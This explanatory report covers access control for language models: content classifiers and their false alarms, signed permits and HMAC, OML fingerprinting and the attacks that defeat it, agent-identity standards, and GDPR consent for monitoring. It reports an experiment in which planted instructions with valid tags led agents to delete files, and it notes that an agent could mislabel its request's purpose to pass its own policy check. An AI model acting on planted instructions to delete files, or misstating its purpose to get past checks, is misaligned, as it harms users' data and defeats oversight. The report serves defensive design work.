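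Screening also takes time. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, estimate that a chip they designed could screen a message in a millisecond or less, 38 to 39 times faster than a current Nvidia processor. That implies up to about 40 milliseconds on the Nvidia processor. Their company, Exstill, is developing the chip, which has not yet been manufactured, and they estimate that better-tuned software on the Nvidia processor would roughly halve that advantage. Even 40 milliseconds is short compared with the half-second to 30 seconds that Uppala gives as typical for a language model's answer.

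### False alarms and referrals

Errors are a bigger problem than delay because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 10 of the million daily requests in the running example are seriously harmful, and a classifier detects 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones.

- It catches 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 harmful requests, so 9 or 10 on a typical day.
- It stops 999,990 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000 harmless ones.

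Only about one in 530 flagged requests is harmful. Perfect detection would catch one more harmful request every two days, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would keep 2,500 harmless requests a day from being flagged.

Anthropic's progress on false alarms is therefore at least as important as its savings. The first classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests, which would be 3,800 a day in the example. Cunningham and colleagues ran the new system on live traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of requests, or 500 in a million. They could not measure detection the same way, because nobody knows how many harmful requests went unnoticed. Detection rates come from staged attacks, and real attackers may behave differently.

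Questions about medicines and poisons look more like dangerous requests than questions about algebra do, so the health-advice app would probably get more than its share of false alarms. Rota (2026), a Microsoft customer, reported on the company's support forum that the filter on its Azure cloud was blocking harmless questions to an assistant that gives information about vaccines. A single complaint doesn't show how common the problem is.

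If people spent two minutes reviewing each flagged request, about 5,000 requests a day would take 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts, and each sender would have to wait for an answer. Requests referred for further review before the model answers therefore usually go to more software. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a downloadable classifier, recommends routing requests by topic and the classifier's confidence. An application might automatically block a request that clearly seeks help with a cyberattack, but send a doubtful request for regulated advice to a stronger classifier or a queue for human review.

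OpenAI's extra checks on biology and cybersecurity requests are automated too. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that a notice about such a check does not by itself mean the company has found a violation. When OpenAI has agreed not to retain a customer's data, it applies additional refusals to individual cybersecurity requests, sometimes in the middle of an answer. This is probably because it has no stored conversations to examine later and must rely more on the check made at the time.

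### How often to ask the authority

The authority can rule on each request separately, issue a permit that covers all of an application's requests for a few minutes, or send the application a copy of the rules to apply itself. The table compares these options for the three applications in the example, assuming that permits last five minutes and the authority updates the rules once a day.

| | Check on every request | Five-minute permit | Rules copied to the application |
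|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts with the authority per day | 1,000,000 | 864 | 3 |
| Delay | Every request waits | Only when an application needs a new permit | None |
| Requests the health-advice app can send after suspension | None | About 350 at most | Up to a day's worth, or more if it ignores the update |
| What the authority learns | Time and sender of each request, and the text if it screens content | Which applications were active, and roughly when | What the application chooses to report |

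Five-minute permits cut the number of contacts with the authority by more than 99.9%, and for many purposes a few hundred requests after a suspension would be tolerable. The authority can shorten the delay before a suspension takes effect by keeping a list of cancelled permits, which the program by Dantuluri and Sundi checks at every decision. The list helps only if whoever checks the permit has a current copy, so fast cancellation still requires frequent contact with the authority.

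A permit issued in advance can't be based on what the messages say, because nobody has written them yet. An authority that relies on such permits must leave content screening to the model host or do without it. This protects users' privacy, since the authority never receives their messages.

Copying the rules to the application gives up the most control, because a malicious application can bypass them. This approach makes sense mainly inside an organisation that runs its own applications. Copying the rules to the gateway is safer. VotalAI's commercial product does this, keeping each customer's policy in fast memory so the gateway doesn't have to fetch it every time.

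### Permission for models that anyone can download

Open-weight models have no central point where an authority could make these checks. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024), short for "open-access, monetizable and loyal", proposes a way for the owner of such a model to require permission for each query anyway, mainly so that the owner can collect a fee whenever a company serves the model to customers.

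The obvious approach is to release the model with software that demands a valid permit before it runs. Anyone with the files could simply delete that step. The company could instead run the model on encrypted data that only the owner can decrypt, but this makes the computation 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. The practical version, OML 1.0, lets the model run without permission and tries to make cheating unprofitable:

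1. A company that wants to host the model signs a licence, puts down a deposit and downloads a copy. The owner has trained secret question-and-answer pairs, called fingerprints, into this copy. In the experiments, the question was the opening of an ordinary-looking paragraph and the answer an unrelated English word.
2. When a user sends a query, the host forwards it to a central platform. The platform records it and returns a signed permission string.
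3. The host runs the model and answers the user.
4. Testers called provers pose as ordinary users and send the host some of the secret questions.
5. If the host gives the secret answer and the platform has no record of permission for that question, the host has used the model without reporting it and loses money from its deposit.

Each secret question works only once, because the host can recognise it after an accusation. Suppose the host fails to report a share *a* of its queries, chosen at random. It will report any one of the prover's questions with probability 1 − *a*, and will report all *n* of them, and so avoid detection, with probability (1 − *a*)ⁿ. A host that hides 1% of its queries has a 37% chance of avoiding detection with 100 questions, but only about a 0.003% chance with 1,024.

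Cheng and colleagues tested the fingerprints on Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. They could add 1,024 without much loss of quality, and 712 of these survived further training on 50,000 other examples. Standing instructions interfered more with the fingerprints. With ten sample instructions placed around the secret questions, a version of the model trained to follow instructions gave the secret answer only 47% of the time on average. When the instructions restricted the model to questions about food, it did so only 4% of the time. Real applications, including the health-advice app, often use restrictions like this. Training the fingerprints together with a variety of instructions raised the average to 98%.

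The calculation also assumes that hosts can't recognise the provers' questions. A host that recognised them would report only those and hide the rest. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) developed attacks for malicious hosts that completely defeated ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful. Four of the five authors had also worked on OML, so the result is unlikely to reflect hostility to the approach. Until fingerprints are shown to withstand such attacks, the detection odds apply only to hosts that cheat in fairly unsophisticated ways.

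The design also requires an honest platform, at least one honest prover, and a deposit worth more than the fees a host could avoid. Provers must be able to reach the service, so a company that runs the model privately for its own staff would not be detected.

Part of the design is in use. Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath (2025) state in *Training AI to be Loyal* that every model released on the platform of Sentient, where they work, carries fingerprints that show which model it descends from. The published evidence for the exchange of queries and permissions consists of the design, a mathematical analysis and laboratory tests of the fingerprints. It includes no trial with real hosts.

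OML 1.0 provides auditing but not access control, because a host could still run a dangerous query that the platform had declined to sign. Its odds of detection are good enough for billing but poor for rare misuse. If a host reports everything except 10 harmful queries in a million, 1,024 secret questions have about a 1% chance of exposing it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that OML 1.0 does not deliver "loyalty", their term for making a model keep to its owner's rules. The platform also sees everything users write, unless hosts send it only a hash of each query.

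### When the check itself fails

When the platform is down, an honest OML host must either stop serving users or break its licence. Any gateway raises the same problem. Suppose the model host and the gateway each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. Both are then working at the same time 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 99.8% of the time. If every request needs both, users lose the service for about 17.5 hours a year, compared with 8.8 hours for the model host alone.

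When a check is unavailable, a gateway can either block all requests (fail closed) or let them through unchecked (fail open). Failing open keeps the service available 99.9% of the time, but in the running example an average of about 1,000 requests a day go unchecked.

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a filter on the Azure service that fails open. If the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request goes through unfiltered and the response includes an error message. An application can check for this message and withhold the answer from its user. The system by Ma and colleagues fails closed when its language model returns unusable output.

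If outages strike at random, failing open does little harm. With 10 harmful requests a day, fewer than four a year would arrive while the gateway was down, whereas a classifier that detects 95% of them would miss about 180 a year even with no outages. But an attacker doesn't have to rely on chance, because a dishonest application can also see from Azure's error message that the filter is off, and anyone able to overload a filter can cause an outage deliberately.

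An authority can decide separately whether each check fails open or closed. Failing closed on identity causes relatively little disruption, because the gateway can keep a recent copy of the register and use it while the authority's main system is down. A content classifier has no such substitute. For the tutoring app, an hour of unfiltered answers is probably better than an hour without the service. Stopping the service is the better choice for a model with strong hacking skills, because one successful request during an outage could do more damage than the interruption.

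## How does the model host know that a request is genuine and approved?

A gateway's checks protect the model only if the model host can tell which requests have passed them. If the authority and the host are separate, such as a state regulator and a commercial provider, each request must arrive with evidence that it passed.

An API key is poor evidence that a request is genuine or approved. Anyone who copies the key can use it, which makes it what *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) calls a pure bearer token. The key is also the same for every request, so it isn't tied to the text and would still be valid if somebody changed "give no doses" to "give doses" along the way. The key doesn't show approval either, because the app had it before the authority examined the request and would still have it after a refusal.

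Encrypting the connection solves only part of this problem. Web traffic normally travels under TLS, the protocol behind the padlock symbol in a browser, which stops outsiders from reading or changing messages. But TLS protects only one connection at a time (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024, *HTTP Message Signatures*). A request from the health-advice app might pass through a router and then the gateway before reaching the host. Both the router and the gateway decrypt the message and encrypt it again, so either could change the text without the host noticing.

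### The fields of a permit

A permit can fill these gaps if it describes one request exactly and carries a tag that the application can't forge. For the question about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets, a permit might have these fields:

| Field | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Health-advice app | Another application using the permit |
| User | A pseudonym, such as u-7f3a | The application using one person's permit for another |
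| Purpose | General health information | An application with two registered purposes using the permit for the wrong one |
| Model version | The version released on 1 November | The application sending the request to a more capable model |
| Prompt hash | A 32-byte hash of everything the model will read | Anyone changing the text after approval |
| Nonce | A long random number | Anyone sending the same request twice |
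| Expiry | 14:05 today | Anyone using the permit after the authority has changed its mind |

The host has to compare each field in the permit with the request it received. A host that ignored the model field would let an application use a permit for a small tutoring model to reach one with strong hacking skills.

The prompt hash covers the whole bundle, including the application's standing instructions and the earlier conversation. It is always 32 bytes long, regardless of the conversation's length. A five-minute permit for all of an application's requests can't include this hash or be single-use, so anyone who copies the permit can use it until it expires, unless the authority ties it to a secret that only the application holds.

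The authority and the host also have to write the fields in exactly the same way. If they ran the fields together, application 12 with user 34 would produce the same text as application 123 with user 4, and one permit would cover both. The HTTP Message Signatures standard avoids this by putting each part of a message on its own line, after its name, in a fixed order.

### Computing and checking the tag

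The simplest suitable tag is a message authentication code (MAC), which two parties compute with a secret key they share. Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti (1997), in *HMAC*, showed how to build one from an ordinary hash function:

HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

H is the hash function, K the secret key and m the message, in this case the fields of the permit. The symbol ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and ⊕ means comparing two pieces bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. The constants ipad and opad are the bytes 0x36 and 0x5C, each repeated to fill one block of the hash function (64 bytes for SHA-256).

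To compute the tag, a program pads the key with zeros to 64 bytes, combines it with ipad, appends the message and hashes the result. It then combines the padded key with opad, appends the first hash and hashes again. The second round is there because, with SHA-256 and similar functions, anyone who saw a plain hash of the key followed by the message could compute the hash of a longer message, with extra text at the end, without knowing the key.

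In the example, the authority and the host share K, and the application never sees it:

1. The health-advice app sends its bundle to the authority, which checks it, fills in the permit and computes the tag.
2. The bundle, the permit and the tag travel to the host, either directly from the authority's gateway or by way of the app.
3. The host hashes the bundle it received and compares the result with the prompt hash in the permit.
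4. The host recomputes the tag from the permit's fields, using its own copy of K, and compares the two tags.
5. The host checks the expiry time and looks for the nonce in its list of used nonces. If the nonce is new, the host adds it to the list and runs the model.

Suppose the app's maker obtains a permit and then changes "give no doses" to "give doses". This changes the bundle's hash, so the host refuses it at step 3. If the maker also writes the new hash into the permit, the tag no longer matches, and the host refuses at step 4. Without K, the maker can only guess the right tag from 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. Both comparisons are necessary because a host that checked only the tag would accept a genuine permit attached to different text, a mistake that Backman and colleagues warn against.

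Harmless changes to a request invalidate its tag just as malicious ones do. Model routers often translate requests from their own format into each provider's, and even compressing the text differently can change the hash. The authority therefore has to approve the request in its final form, or the host has to accept a new tag from whoever reformatted it. The second option means trusting the router not to change anything else.

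### Sending the same request twice

Someone could copy a permit and send it again, which is called a replay. The copy's tag would still be valid, so the host also checks the permit's nonce against a list of used nonces. The host can delete a nonce once its permit has expired, which keeps the list short. At a million requests a day and five minutes per permit, the list holds only about 3,500 nonces.

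Keeping one list is harder when many servers answer requests. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) note in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* that strict single-use checks may not be feasible if the servers behind one address share no memory. If 20 servers each keep their own list, one permit could work 20 times. A shared list prevents this, but every request must then wait for it, and the host must decide what to do when the list is unavailable.

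Because each permit works only once, even an honest application needs a new one if the connection drops after the host has recorded the nonce but before the answer arrives. The nonce prevents reuse of the permit but not of the human approval behind it, so an application could still use that approval to request a second permit.

### Settling a dispute

If a user of the health-advice app takes a dangerous dose, an investigator may ask who approved the request. The host might produce a permit with a valid tag, while the authority says it never issued that permit. The tag can't show who is right, because the host also has K and could have computed the tag itself. Giving K to the investigator would only add another party able to make valid tags.

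Even if the host is honest, somebody who breaks into its systems and copies K can make permits that look exactly like the authority's.

A digital signature removes this ambiguity by using two keys. The authority signs the permit with a private key that it never shares, and the host checks the signature with the matching public key, which can't create signatures. An investigator can later check the same permit independently. The authority therefore can't credibly deny having signed it, a property called non-repudiation.

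The authority could still deny signing a permit by claiming that somebody stole its private key. The parties can agree in advance that the authority is responsible for every signature made before it reports a theft. But a thief can backdate a permit, so they would also need a trustworthy record of when each permit appeared.

The authority's signature also does not prove that the app sent the request. If the app's maker might deny that the app sent it, the app needs its own private key and must sign the request before the authority approves it. The host can then prove to an outsider who sent the request and who approved it.

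| | MAC (HMAC with SHA-256) | Digital signature (Ed25519, a common type) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can make a valid tag | The authority and the host | The authority only |
| Who can check it | The authority and the host | Anyone with the public key |
| Time to check one permit | About a microsecond | Up to about 100 microseconds |
| Size | 32 bytes | 64 bytes |
| Keys for one authority and ten hosts | Ten secrets, one for each host | One private key and one public key |
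| After a theft | The authority and the affected host agree on a new secret | The authority publishes a new public key, and all ten hosts stop accepting the old one |

Public-key certificates require more computation, which is partly why Birgisson and colleagues objected to them, but the difference hardly matters for language models. At 100 microseconds each, checking a million signatures a day takes 100 seconds of processor time, while one answer can take several seconds. They also worried that certificates create long-lived identities that services can use to link a person's activities. This matters less when the signer is a regulator or a registered company, but the objection would apply fully if each end user had to sign.

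A MAC is therefore a reasonable choice when one organisation runs both the gateway and the model, because there is no second party to dispute a request. When the authority and the host are separate, a signature is worth the small extra overhead, especially if either might later have to answer to a court.

Public keys don't need to be secret, but the host has to know whose they are. An attacker who replaced the authority's public key in the host's settings with their own could issue permits that the host would accept. Registration is a convenient time to record an application's key, because the authority is already checking who the operator is.

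### Stolen and outdated keys

A thief who steals the health-advice app's private key can send requests in that app's name, but each request still needs a permit. Theft of the authority's private key is more damaging because the thief can then approve any request for any application.

Authorities can keep such a key in a hardware security module, a device that signs data on request but is built never to release the key. *Secure Tool Manifest and Digital Signing Solution* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a design for AI systems that operate external tools. The software puts each tool request in a fixed format, checks it against a set of rules, hashes it and has the module sign the hash. Other software checks the signature before the tool runs. The security analysis assumes that attackers can't extract the key. That is reasonable for the device, but an intruder who takes over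 the software that sends it hashes can have it sign false permits without extracting the key.

Replacing keys regularly limits how long a stolen key is useful. Krawczyk and colleagues recommend using random keys at least as long as the hash (32 bytes for SHA-256) and changing them periodically, even when nobody suspects a theft. If each permit names the key that made it, the authority can switch to a new key while the host accepts both for another five minutes, until the last old permit expires. After a known theft, the host has to reject the old key immediately, so some genuine requests will fail.

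Cancelling a single permit is easier. Birgisson and colleagues list four general methods for withdrawing permission:

- issuing credentials that expire very quickly
- requiring fresh evidence with each use
- consulting an external list of cancelled credentials
- splitting a credential, so that its holder has to collect a new piece before using it

An authority that issues one permit per request already has the first two, so it can suspend an application by no longer issuing it permits.

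An auditor may examine a permit for the first time two years after it was issued, and anyone who has obtained the MAC key by then can forge a permit with an old date. According to Krawczyk and colleagues, breaking a MAC scheme does no harm to messages that were authenticated earlier, unlike breaking encryption, which can expose old secrets. This is true if the recipient checked the tag on arrival. An auditor who first checks it later needs separate evidence that the permit existed at the time, such as a log whose entries are linked by a chain of hashes.

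### Tying the answer to the request

So far, the host can verify the request it receives. The app still can't verify the response, so a dishonest router could send the request to a cheaper model or return the answer to a different question.

HTTP Message Signatures describes how the host can sign its response together with parts of the original request. For the health-advice app, the host could sign the hash of the answer, the hash of the prompt and the model version together. If the app showed its user a dose that the model never recommended, an auditor with the signed response could compare it with the text the app displayed. The same record would protect the app's maker if the model had recommended the dose.

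The method works only if the app included a hash of the text in its request and kept a copy of what it sent. If a router altered the request on the way, the host signs a hash of the altered version, which doesn't match the app's copy. The mismatch shows that something changed, but not who changed it.

Chat products usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, but the host can hash the full answer only when it is finished. The user may therefore have read the answer before the app can check the signature. The signature also shows only that the host vouches for the answer, so a host that secretly ran a smaller model could still sign a claim that the larger one wrote it.

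### Which standards do which job

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, already has specifications for the main parts of this, so authorities don't have to invent most of it.

| Specification | Function | Does it protect the prompt? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMAC (RFC 2104) | Computes a tag with a shared key | Yes, if the tagged message includes the prompt or its hash | Informational document, 1997 |
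| HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421) | Signs chosen parts of a web request or response | Only if the sender adds and signs a hash of the text | Proposed Standard, 2024 |
| DPoP (RFC 9449) | Ties an access token to its holder's private key | No | Proposed Standard, 2023 |
| Macaroons | Let a holder narrow a permission before passing it on | Only if a restriction names the prompt's hash | Research design, 2014 |

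HTTP Message Signatures comes closest to the permit described above. It has fields for the creation time, expiry, nonce and key, and it works with either MACs or digital signatures. The authority could send the application, user, purpose and model as extra fields and sign those too. The signature stays valid even if an attacker changes anything the authority left unsigned.

DPoP is useful for permits that cover many requests. It extends OAuth, a widely used system in which one server issues tokens that give access to another server. The health-advice app would create a pair of keys and prove to the authority that it holds the private one. The authority would issue a token that identifies the public key. With every request, the app would use its private key to sign a short proof containing the web address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. Someone who copied only the token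 couldn't produce these proofs.

However, an application can prepare proofs in advance. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who generates them on a bank computer and later uses them on another machine, outside the bank's audit controls. The server can prevent this by requiring each proof to contain a recent nonce chosen by the server. DPoP proofs also deliberately omit the message body, which contains the prompt. A router that can read the traffic could therefore replace the question about ibuprofen with any other text without invalidating the proof, so an authority that wants to verify the text also needs a prompt hash.

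Macaroons let the holder of a permission pass on a weaker version without asking whoever issued it. The host starts with a secret key K and computes a chain of tags:

T₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

T₁ = HMAC(T₀, "tutoring model only")

T₂ = HMAC(T₁, "expires at 17:00")

The holder receives the text of the restrictions and the last tag, T₂. Suppose the tutoring app's maker wants a contractor to test the app for an hour. The maker uses T₂ as the key for another restriction, "expires at 15:00", and gives the contractor the resulting tag. The contractor can add restrictions but can't remove any, because that would require an earlier tag, which nobody can calculate from a later one. The host knows K, so it can recompute the chain and check that the request satisfies every restriction.

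A restriction can also require fresh proof from someone else. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of approval by an abuse-detection service. A model host could use this to give an application long-term access on condition that the authority approves each request.

Only the host can check an ordinary macaroon, so it is no more useful in a dispute than any other MAC. In slides on macaroons, Madden (2024) gives the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them and describes the most common library as quirky and not widely liked. Madden also shows how they can carry standard OAuth fields, so an organisation could add macaroons to an existing OAuth system.

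### Current work on agent identity

Standards bodies are now applying these tools to AI agents. They focus mainly on how an agent identifies itself to the services it uses, but an application calling a model faces much the same problem.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, proposes best practices based on existing standards and defines no new protocol. The July version has contributors from Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and several identity and security companies. API Evangelist, a site about APIs, reports that the draft calls fixed API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity and recommends signed messages or similar proofs instead. The IETF's working group on identity for software services has adopted the draft, which is now the basis of a group document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means that the group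 has agreed to work on the subject, but it doesn't make the text a standard.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and asked the public how organisations should identify, authorise and audit agents and achieve non-repudiation (NIST, 2026). According to a conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, NIST received over 600 formal responses and plans a project to demonstrate suitable methods. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments but still lists the status as "Soliciting Comments". An authority that wants permits soon will have to assemble its own format from the older specifications.

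### A test of single-use tokens

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested HMAC tags and single-use tokens with AI agents that could delete files. In the experiments, attackers could plant false instructions in an agent's stored memory. Software outside the model checked the HMAC tag on every memory record and discarded any record that failed. To delete files, the agent also needed a single-use token that named the folder it could delete from. These results come from the corrected version of October 2026, which narrows several claims in the August original.

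The software rejected all 750 bad records in the main test. There were 150 of each kind: records with a tag from the wrong key, altered records, expired records, records with a used nonce and records with no tag. As Leong acknowledges, the checks follow fixed rules, so the number of trials is less impressive than it looks, because code that rejects one wrong tag will reject the other 149. The test mainly shows that the checks were connected correctly.

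All the mistakes found were in the code around the cryptography. In a separate set of attacks, a record dated ten minutes in the future passed the expiry check because the program calculated its age as minus 600 seconds, which was below the limit of 300. Leong fixed this by rejecting records dated more than five seconds ahead. Shortcuts inside the permitted folder could also lead to files outside it. An older check that compared only folder names would have allowed all 34 such attempts, while a newer one that followed the shortcuts refused them all. A model permit could fail in a similar way if it named "the latest version", because the host can point that name at a more capable model after the authority has approved the request.

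To test whether each token could be used only once, Leong presented 452 tokens a second time, immediately after their first use, and the software rejected every one. The test ran within one running program, so it did not cover replays in a later session or after a restart, and the prototype had no way to replace or revoke keys. These gaps matter because a real gateway would keep its key when it restarts. Unless it had also saved its list of used nonces, it would accept a used token again until the token expired. Leong tested simultaneous replays only on separate components, so the results don't show whether a complete system could accept two copies of a token that arrive together.

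### Genuine requests can still be harmful

In another part of the experiment, Leong gave the agents harmful instructions that carried a valid tag, as if a trusted program had read an attacker's text and passed it on. The system held a valid token for the folder that the attacker wanted to empty. The agents deleted files there in 31 of 42 trials, and the software allowed it because every tag and token was genuine. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro deleted files every time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 3 of 14 trials. When Leong let the models write longer outputs, Claude's figure rose to 8 of 14.

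RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks*, a short security guide, lists authentication and data integrity separately from authorisation, the decision about what somebody may do. A valid tag shows that a request came from someone with the right key and that nobody has changed it since. A valid permit also shows that the authority approved the request, but not that the approval was wise. Confidence that the text is harmless and that the application's stated purpose is true depends on the checks the authority made before signing.

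If the health-advice app's maker removes the rule about doses and then asks for a permit, the authority will hash and sign the new instructions unless it detects the change through another check. The permit will still give the old purpose, and its signature will be valid.

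## Whose consent is needed, and how is it recorded?

A valid permit shows that the authority approved a request, but the people whose data or money it involves may not have agreed to anything. Suppose the health-advice app adds an agent that can read a user's prescriptions at an online pharmacy and reorder them, and the maker updates its registration to match. A user, Maria, connects her pharmacy account. She then types in her father's diagnoses and asks whether he could take one of her medicines. This request involves three separate agreements, besides the permit:

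| Agreement | Who gives it | What it allows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| To act for someone | Maria | The app reads and reorders her prescriptions | Whether anyone may record her messages |
| To be monitored | Maria | The gateway checks and logs her messages | Whether the app may order anything |
| To use a third person's data or likeness | Her father | The app and the model host process his diagnoses | Whether Maria agrees to anything |
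| Permit, for comparison | The authority | The model host answers this request | Whether Maria or her father agreed |

Maria can give her agreements on a screen in the app. The app has no contact with her father, so probably nobody asks him.

### An OAuth consent flow

OAuth, the token system behind many "connect your account" buttons, handles the agreement to act. For Maria's pharmacy account, it would typically work like this:

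1. The app sends Maria's browser to the pharmacy's login page, along with the app's ID and the scopes it wants. A scope is a named permission, such as "read prescriptions" or "place repeat orders".
2. Maria logs in at the pharmacy, so the app never sees her password. The pharmacy shows her the app's name and the scopes, and she approves.
3. The pharmacy sends her browser back to the app with a single-use code.
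4. The app's server exchanges the code for an access token that lasts an hour and a refresh token that lasts 90 days. The pharmacy chooses these durations.
5. The app presents the access token whenever it reads or reorders prescriptions. When that token expires, the app uses the refresh token to get another without asking Maria again.
6. Maria can withdraw by pressing "disconnect" in her pharmacy account, which cancels the refresh token.

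Her consent therefore lasts up to 90 days, although no access token lasts more than an hour. After she disconnects, the current access token may still work for the rest of its hour unless the pharmacy checks a list of cancelled tokens.

*Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) describes OAuth scopes as "discrete, static, and binary". A scope can let the app read Maria's prescriptions, but it can't require the app to delete them after the session or keep them from other agents. The Rich Authorization Requests extension lets an app describe what it wants in more detail, but it has no way to ask for consent again when a service changes its terms. OAuth also doesn't control what the app does with the prescriptions after it receives them. Maria's approval at the pharmacy doesn't cover sending them to a model host or storing them in a log.

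### Requests in progress and existing logs

When Maria disconnects, the agent may be halfway through an order. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) records withdrawals and the start of each action in the same database. An action can't start once a withdrawal is recorded, but the system finishes any action that has already started, because the pharmacy may already have the order. Kadaboina's design blocks all further actions as soon as a service changes its terms, and leaves open whether long tasks should get a grace period to finish.

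A request to a language model is easier to abandon, since the host can stop generating the answer and the app can discard any output. But by then the host has processed the prompt, and the gateway may have logged it.

What happens to that log depends on the law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explains in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) that the operator must stop any processing that relied on the consent and delete the data, unless it has another legal basis for keeping them. The operator can't silently switch to a new basis after someone withdraws consent.

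An operator should therefore decide on the legal basis for each part of the log before recording anything. The health-advice app might store conversations with users' consent, while the gateway keeps the time, decision and hash of each request on another legal basis. If Maria withdraws her consent, the app deletes her conversations but the gateway keeps its entries. Those entries probably still count as personal data if they carry her pseudonym, so the operator needs a valid basis other than consent for keeping them.

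The operator must also be able to prove that Maria consented. The EDPB suggests keeping information about the session and a copy of what she saw on the screen, and says that pointing to a correctly configured website is not enough. Once the processing ends, the operator may keep this proof only as long as a legal obligation or possible legal claim strictly requires, which can be longer than it keeps the data.

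### When consent can justify monitoring

Consent is one of six legal bases for using personal data under the GDPR. The EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026), a short summary for organisations, lists four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Freely given: the person can refuse or withdraw without suffering for it.
- Specific: each purpose gets its own consent, and "improving user experience" is too vague to be one.
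- Informed: the person knows who is using which data, for what purpose, and that they can withdraw.
- Unambiguous: the person does something to agree, so a pre-ticked box doesn't count.

The main obstacle to valid consent for monitoring is the requirement that it be freely given. In one of the EDPB's examples, a photo-editing app works only for people who agree to location tracking and targeted advertising. Their consent is invalid because editing photos requires neither. A gateway that turns away everyone who refuses logging faces the same objection. Its operator could argue that the service can't run safely without logs, but then users have no real choice and another legal basis fits better.

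If people could refuse monitoring, their consent would be valid, but anyone planning to misuse the model would refuse, so the monitoring would be nearly useless. Withdrawing consent must also be as easy as giving it, so a user who had agreed could switch off the monitoring just before sending a harmful request.

Operators often rely on legitimate interests rather than consent. This legal basis requires them to weigh their own reasons against the effect on users. Users can object, but the operator can continue if its reasons are compelling enough. When a law requires the records, the operator can rely on that legal obligation instead. A state acting as the authority would normally need a public task set out in law, since the European Data Protection Board considers it unlikely that public bodies can rely on consent.

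Using health data is harder to justify. The GDPR prohibits processing them unless a specific exception applies, and the exceptions don't include a contract or legitimate interests. They do include explicit consent, which can be valid when the service needs the data. The EDPB gives the example of a company that asks short-sighted customers for their prescriptions to make custom ski goggles, and sells standard goggles to customers who don't want to share theirs. By the same reasoning, the health-advice app can probably obtain valid consent to use Maria's prescriptions to answer her question. Logging the question for the authority is harder to justify, because the app could answer without the log. The operator would need another exception, such as a law that permits the monitoring in the public interest, or would have to keep health details out of the log. Maria's consent also doesn't cover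 her father's diagnoses.

These rules may change, because a proposed EU reform would let organisations use personal data to develop and operate AI systems without first obtaining consent. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals in Ireland's financial sector opposed the reform. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) reports that member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026. They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

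### Employers and schools

An employee who fears annoying the boss can't freely refuse to be monitored, so the EDPB concludes that consent can't be the legal basis for most processing of staff data. Its example of an exception is an office where a film crew is working and employees who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere. A company that routes all its staff's AI requests through a gateway offers no such alternative, so it needs another legal basis. Accepting the model provider's terms doesn't provide one, because the company agrees to them for itself, not for its employees.

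Public schools have similar power over their pupils. The EDPB accepts that a school can ask for consent to print pupils' photographs in a magazine, since those who refuse lose nothing. But if a teacher sets homework in the tutoring app, pupils who refuse consent miss part of the lesson.

When an online service offered directly to children relies on consent, a child can give it from the age of 16, or from as young as 13 in countries that have lowered the limit. Below that age, someone with parental responsibility must give or authorise consent, and the provider must make reasonable efforts to verify that they have. A school's purchase of the tutoring app doesn't replace a parent's consent.

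### Anumati: linked records of consent and adherence

AI agents increasingly accept terms of service on people's behalf. Kadaboina points out that under the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a contract formed by a software agent can bind the person it acts for, even if that person doesn't know about the contract.

Kadaboina had earlier built a system that recorded which version of a company's terms each user had accepted. The records were precise, but the median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. Anumati, whose name is Sanskrit for "consent", is designed to get more than a click from an agent. It uses three kinds of linked record:

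- A policy document divides a service's terms into clauses. Each clause has a permanent ID, and the whole document has a version number and a hash.
- A consent record contains the policy's hash and states, for every clause, whether the agent understood it and whether it disputes it. Each record points to the previous one.
- An adherence event records the agent's decision before an action. It cites the relevant clause, gives the agent's reasoning and ends in permit, deny or escalate.

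If an agent disputes one clause, the service blocks only the functions that clause governs. The agent must consent again when the terms change, when it starts acting for a different person, or when its model, tools or instructions change. Each consent record includes a hash of the agent's configuration so that changes to the agent can be detected.

In a demonstration, a marketing agent accepted a data-analysis agent's terms, which prohibited behavioural profiling. The marketing agent's own check later blocked its request for an analysis for profiling, but allowed one for statistical analysis. The marketing agent stated the purpose of each request itself, so the check would probably have allowed the profiling if the agent had called it "statistical analysis".

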